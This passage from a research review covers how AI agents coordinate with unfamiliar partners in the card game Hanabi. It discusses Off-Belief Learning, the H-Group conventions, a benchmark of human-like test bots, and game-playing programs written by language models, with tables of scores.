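The agent valued a hint only by the final scores that followed in simulation, not by information gain. It always had access to its partner's strategy, so the experiment shows how much correct predictions help, but not how an agent could make them about a stranger.

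### Off-Belief Learning

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) tried to train agents without a model of the partner and without the private codes that self-play produces. Their method fixes how an agent interprets past moves and lets it learn the rest.

Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) explains the idea with a small game. Alice sees a card that is red or blue, and Bob has to guess its colour. A correct guess wins $5. Alice can send Bob the number 1 or 2 for free, or pay $1 to show him the card. Agents trained in self-play settle on a code, such as 1 for red, and win $5 every time. Two agents from separate training runs share a code only half the time, so they average $2.50, which is no better than guessing.

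In Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats Alice's past moves as if she had chosen them at random, so he learns nothing from a number. He can still learn whether a card is red or blue by seeing it. Alice learns to show him the card, and they win $4 whether or not they trained together.

This works only because Alice expects Bob to use what he sees. If she expected his future moves to be random too, she would not pay to show him anything. An older approach, cognitive hierarchies, has this problem because its first level learns the best response to a partner who always moves at random.

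The method can be repeated to build a series of levels. Let $B_{k-1}(x)$ be the probability that the hidden cards are $x$ if every past move had come from a player at level $k-1$, with random play as level 0. A player at level $k$ values a move $a$ at

$$Q_k(a)=\sum_x B_{k-1}(x)\,V_k(x,a),$$

where $V_k(x,a)$ is the expected final score if the player makes that move and everybody then plays at level $k$. So a player assumes that its partner was one level below in the past but will play at the same level from now on. Hu and colleagues prove that each level has exactly one solution, for a given amount of randomness in how players choose among moves. Separate training runs should therefore arrive at nearly the same strategy.

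At level 1, players read hints almost literally. They still choose hints carefully because they expect their partner to act on the facts. They value a hint's information only as far as it raises the expected final score, much as the net worth $G(a)$ does with a literal receiver.

Level 1 averaged 20.92 points in self-play. Outer, which also takes hints literally, averaged about 14 in two-player games. Some of the gap must come from better plays and discards, but agents that take hints literally can score far higher than the early ones did.

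A level 2 player knows that a level 1 partner hints for a reason. If level 1 players tend to hint at cards that are about to be useful, a level 2 player can take a hint as evidence that the card is playable. It can also learn from a partner passing up a move that looked good, because the partner has probably seen a reason not to make it.

### What changes from level 1 to level 5

Fukushima and colleagues ran the trained agents through 1,000 self-play games at each level and measured the convention gap, the difference between the failure rate predicted from literal content and the actual rate.

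| Level | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Almost all of the drop in failures happens between levels 1 and 2. After that, the agents act on fewer facts, playing cards that look increasingly risky based on the literal information alone, but they fail about as often. By level 5, the gap is close to the 26.2 points of human pairs, although the agents never trained on human games. The figures come from one trained agent per level, so they don't show how much the gap varies between training runs.

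Agents at different levels can misunderstand each other. When a level 1 agent in the first seat had a level 5 partner and played cards that no hint had touched, those plays failed 19.5 points more often than the literal content of the hints predicted. The level 5 partner presumably had a reason for not hinting those cards, which a literal reader misses. These were only 4% of the level 1 agent's plays, so its overall gap was still close to zero.

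Hu and colleagues paired their agents with one trained to imitate human games and with two other types of learning agent. The level 1 agent cooperated better with the human imitator than earlier methods had, and higher-level agents did even better with all of these partners.

### Conventions that people write down

The H-Group conventions, which players on hanab.live commonly use, come in levels of difficulty. Chirra and colleagues list the main rules of Level 1:

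- A player with nothing better to do discards their oldest untouched card, called the chop.
- Each hint is about one card, its focus. If the hint touches the chop, the chop is the focus. Otherwise it is the newest card that the hint touches for the first time.
- A hint normally means "play the focus", now or once the cards below it are down. If the focus is the chop, the hint may instead mean "don't discard this". Players protect 5s and 2s by naming the rank, and they can also protect the last copy of another card that the team needs.
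- Every card that a hint touches should be useful eventually, and a normal hint should touch at least one new card.

In an example from the H-Group documentation, with white in place of purple, the red, green and blue stacks are at 3, yellow is at 4 and white is at 2. Ben has received no hints, and Ann says "4", touching only his second-oldest card. The hint alone would allow a 4 of any colour. Under the conventions, the card is the red, green or blue 4, because only those are playable, so Ben can play it.

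Under the same rules, the most informative hint, "red", misleads Ben in the opening hand used earlier, where he holds the red 2 to red 5 and the blue 1. If the red 5 is his oldest card, "red" touches the chop, so the red 5 becomes the focus. A colour hint can't be a request to save a 5, and no red card has been played, so Ben concludes that the card is the red 1. He plays it, and the team loses a life and its only red 5.

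The last rule and an information rule both discourage repeating known facts. But an information rule gives full credit for touching useless cards, which the conventions tell players to avoid.

### A test with human-like bots

Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduces bots that play like people to serve as standard test partners.

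The researchers first trained neural networks to copy human moves from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live. These networks played poorly in situations that the games didn't cover. In self-play, the two-player networks lost all three lives in 11% to 18% of games, and the three-player networks in 66% to 76%. The researchers then trained them further in self-play, with a penalty for drifting from human-like behaviour. After that, they lost all three lives in fewer than 0.4% of games.

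Several checks suggest that the bots still play in a human way. On unseen games, the two-player bots predicted the exact human move 63% of the time, compared with 66% to 71% for the original copies. The researchers also counted whether players had learned a card's colour, rank or both from hints before playing it. In two-player games, people knew an average of 0.88 of these two facts per card, and the bots knew 0.86 to 0.88. Both averages are below one, which suggests that these players rely heavily on conventions.

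Each entrant in the challenge gets 1,000 games with the bots. The researchers keep the bots private so that nobody can train against them, but they released 3,079 human games for training. A team that loses its third life scores zero.

| Agent paired with the bots | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| The bots themselves | 22.76 | 20.86 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
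| Trained to partner a copy of human play | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Trained to partner a varied group of agents | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Bots' own method, using only the released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given H-Group conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Copy of human play | 2.12 | 3.31 |

Off-Belief Learning got the best two-player result without using any human games. Other-Play, the colour-relabelling method, averaged 13.91 but had a median of 19, so it either worked well with the bots or failed badly.

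More human data makes a large difference. When the researchers built the copy of human play from the whole collection of about 100,000 games, an agent trained to partner with it averaged 22.59 in two-player games, almost as high as the bots themselves. Few real tasks have that much recorded human play.

None of the agents in the table scores hints by information gain. The test partners learned from people who share the H-Group conventions, so a high score with them may not carry over to beginners. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the bots themselves still need testing with people.

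### Language models that choose each move

DeepSeek-R1 is a general-purpose language model with no special training for Hanabi. It played only 100 games in each setting of the challenge. Its median score in two-player games was zero with or without the conventions, which means it lost all three lives in at least half of those games.

Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 language models more thoroughly, though only with other language models as partners. Each model played 40 games in self-play, ten for each team size, and teams kept their points after a third lost life. The researchers used three set-ups named after characters from the Sherlock Holmes stories:

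- In Watson, the prompt described the current state of the game, including what each partner had learned directly from hints.
- Sherlock added the possible colours and ranks of every card, general advice on strategy and instructions to work out probabilities step by step.
- In Mycroft, the model had to keep its own notes from turn to turn about what everybody knew.

Models trained to reason at length generally scored above 13 points, and other models below 10. The best averaged about 15 to 18, depending on the set-up and team size. Sherlock added 2.7 points on average for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini but only 0.6 for o4-mini. It lowered the scores of almost all the models that don't reason at length.

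Listing the possible cards did not appear to help by itself. In a separate experiment, Grok-3-mini played the same five-player deck ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 14.5 with a prompt from an earlier benchmark that listed the possibilities, 15.4 without the list, and 16.1 with Sherlock, which told it to calculate with them. Ten games per prompt is too few to rank such close scores.

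One typical error was repeating a hint, which models often did when the prompt left out what their partners already knew. Osawa's forgetful agent, Internal, made the same error. The researchers also added a notice about the final round to discourage models from hinting to players who had no turns left and so couldn't use the hint.

The language models rated every legal move from −1 to 1 using their own judgement, not a fixed measure of information. In cross-play, mixed teams scored between their weaker and stronger members' self-play scores. That is much better than the near-total failures of some learning agents, but language models learn from similar text and may share habits that a person or a trained Hanabi agent lacks.

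These models are several generations old, and language models have improved a great deal since. Researchers have also found another way to use language models in Hanabi.

### Programs that language models write

Chirra and colleagues had language models write programs to play Hanabi instead of playing it move by move themselves. Each model had two hours to write its program, test it in self-play and revise it. The finished program played without help from the model. The researchers told each model to avoid private conventions and aim for a high score with independently written partners, though the model could not measure that score.

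The Claude Fable 5.1 program mentioned earlier, which looks for hints that prevent a harmful discard, does so with a simple formula. Let $d_0$ be the card that the program expects its partner to discard without a hint, $d_a$ the card it expects after hint $a$, and $L(d)$ the cost of losing card $d$. The hint earns a bonus of

$$w\,[L(d_0)-L(d_a)],$$

where $w$ is a fixed weight. Suppose Ben is about to discard the red 5. If "5" would make him discard a spare card instead, it gets a bonus. If another hint would leave the red 5 next in line, it gets none. The bonus turns negative if a hint would shift the discard from a harmless card to an important one, which can happen when it touches the harmless card.

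The same program adjusts how it reads hints. It marks cards that a partner's hint seems to recommend playing and treats them as safer to play than the literal facts justify. If a marked card fails, the program reduces this extra confidence, and after a second failure it relies only on the hints' literal content. It also becomes more cautious as the team loses lives. With a partner like Outer, whose hints often touch unplayable cards, these adjustments could save the game, but the team may first lose up to two of its three lives.

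Information gain still has a small role in a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote to follow the H-Group conventions. For a normal hint, the program adds 2 points for each card that the partner learns is playable and 0.75 for each newly touched card. It subtracts 4 points for each newly touched card that is useless or a duplicate. A hint that prevents an urgent discard gets 1,000 points.

Sometimes the program has to hint without a good conventional reason, because the team has all eight tokens or because hints have touched every card in its own hand. Only then does it measure literal information. With $K_j$ and $K'_j$ again standing for a card's candidates before and after the hint, the score includes

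$$0.2\sum_j\ln\frac{1+|K_j|}{1+|K'_j|}.$$

Even a hint that touched all five cards of a fresh hand would gain less than 1.5 points from this term. The program adds 4 points for a card that the partner will learn is playable and 3 for one they will learn is useless, so information mostly breaks ties. It also rejects a forced hint that it predicts the partner would misread.

### How the programs did with strangers

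Chirra and colleagues tested the programs in two-player games with the human-like bots and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that hobbyists wrote to follow the H-Group conventions. To produce the programs, they ran each model six times without the conventions and six times with a written description of Level 1. A game scored zero if the players lost three lives.

| Agent | Self-play | Separate runs together | Human-like bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
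|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-randomness self-play | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.93 | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| – with conventions | 18.59 | 18.26 | 16.92 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.00 | 19.35 | 18.60 | 12.38 |
| – with conventions | 20.05 | 19.09 | 17.75 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
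| – with conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| – with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

The two trained agents in the first rows do better in self-play and with agents from other runs of the same method. With the Will-Hanabi bot, every program does better than either of them, even without the conventions. With the human-like bots, the best programs are about level with Off-Belief Learning. (Its 19.70 here is lower than the 21.04 in the original challenge, so small differences between the two papers mean little.)

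The written conventions raised scores with the Will-Hanabi bot by 5 to 11 points. The programs from Claude Fable 5.1 came within a point of the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself. With the human-like bots, two models gained slightly and two lost slightly, but all four changes could be due to chance. One likely reason the conventions didn't clearly help there is that the people those bots learned from mix many H-Group techniques, while the programs had only the first level.

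The models could recall some of the conventions even when the researchers left them out. The four models quizzed on the Level 1 rules earned 83% to 89% of the points from memory, but got only 42% to 75% right when applying the rules to example positions. This knowledge may help explain why programs written without the conventions still outscored the trained agents when paired with the Will-Hanabi bot.

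Weaker models sometimes did worse when given the conventions. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged 13.82 in self-play without the conventions and 1.54 with them. A program that implements a convention wrongly may play cards because of messages its partner never sent.

Chirra and colleagues suspected that handwritten code struggles to keep track of beliefs over a long game, which neural networks learn to do in training. They combined the two by training a network in self-play while rewarding it for choosing the same moves as one of the programs. The training minimises

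$$\mathcal L_{\text{self-play}}+0.2\,\mathcal L_{\text{imitation}},$$

where the first term falls as the score rises and the second falls as the network agrees more with the program. Networks guided by GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 24.28 in self-play, 21.75 with the human-like bots and 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot. The last two were the highest scores in the study with those partners, and the networks gave up almost nothing in self-play. The researchers did not test the programs or the networks with people.

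The advantage over ordinary self-play training also held in larger teams. Paired with the Will-Hanabi bot, GPT-6 Astra's convention-following programs averaged 22.72 points with three players and 20.91 with five, while networks trained by self-play alone averaged 7.18 and 11.94.

In three-player games, some of the programs could also use a move called a finesse, in which the first player to act on a hint is not the one who receives it. Suppose the red stack is at 1, Ben holds the red 2, and Cal, who plays after him, holds the red 3. Ann tells Cal which card is red. Ben can see that Cal's card isn't playable yet, so he infers that he holds the red 2 and plays it. Cal then plays the red 3.

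The simplest kind of finesse was possible on about one turn in 250. GPT-6 Astra's programs with the conventions gave the required hint on 43% of those turns, and both cards were then played on 32%. The programs without the conventions almost never gave the hint and never completed the move. Ann's hint contains no literal information about Ben's hand, so an agent that counted what it told each partner would count nothing for Ben, who acts on the hint first.
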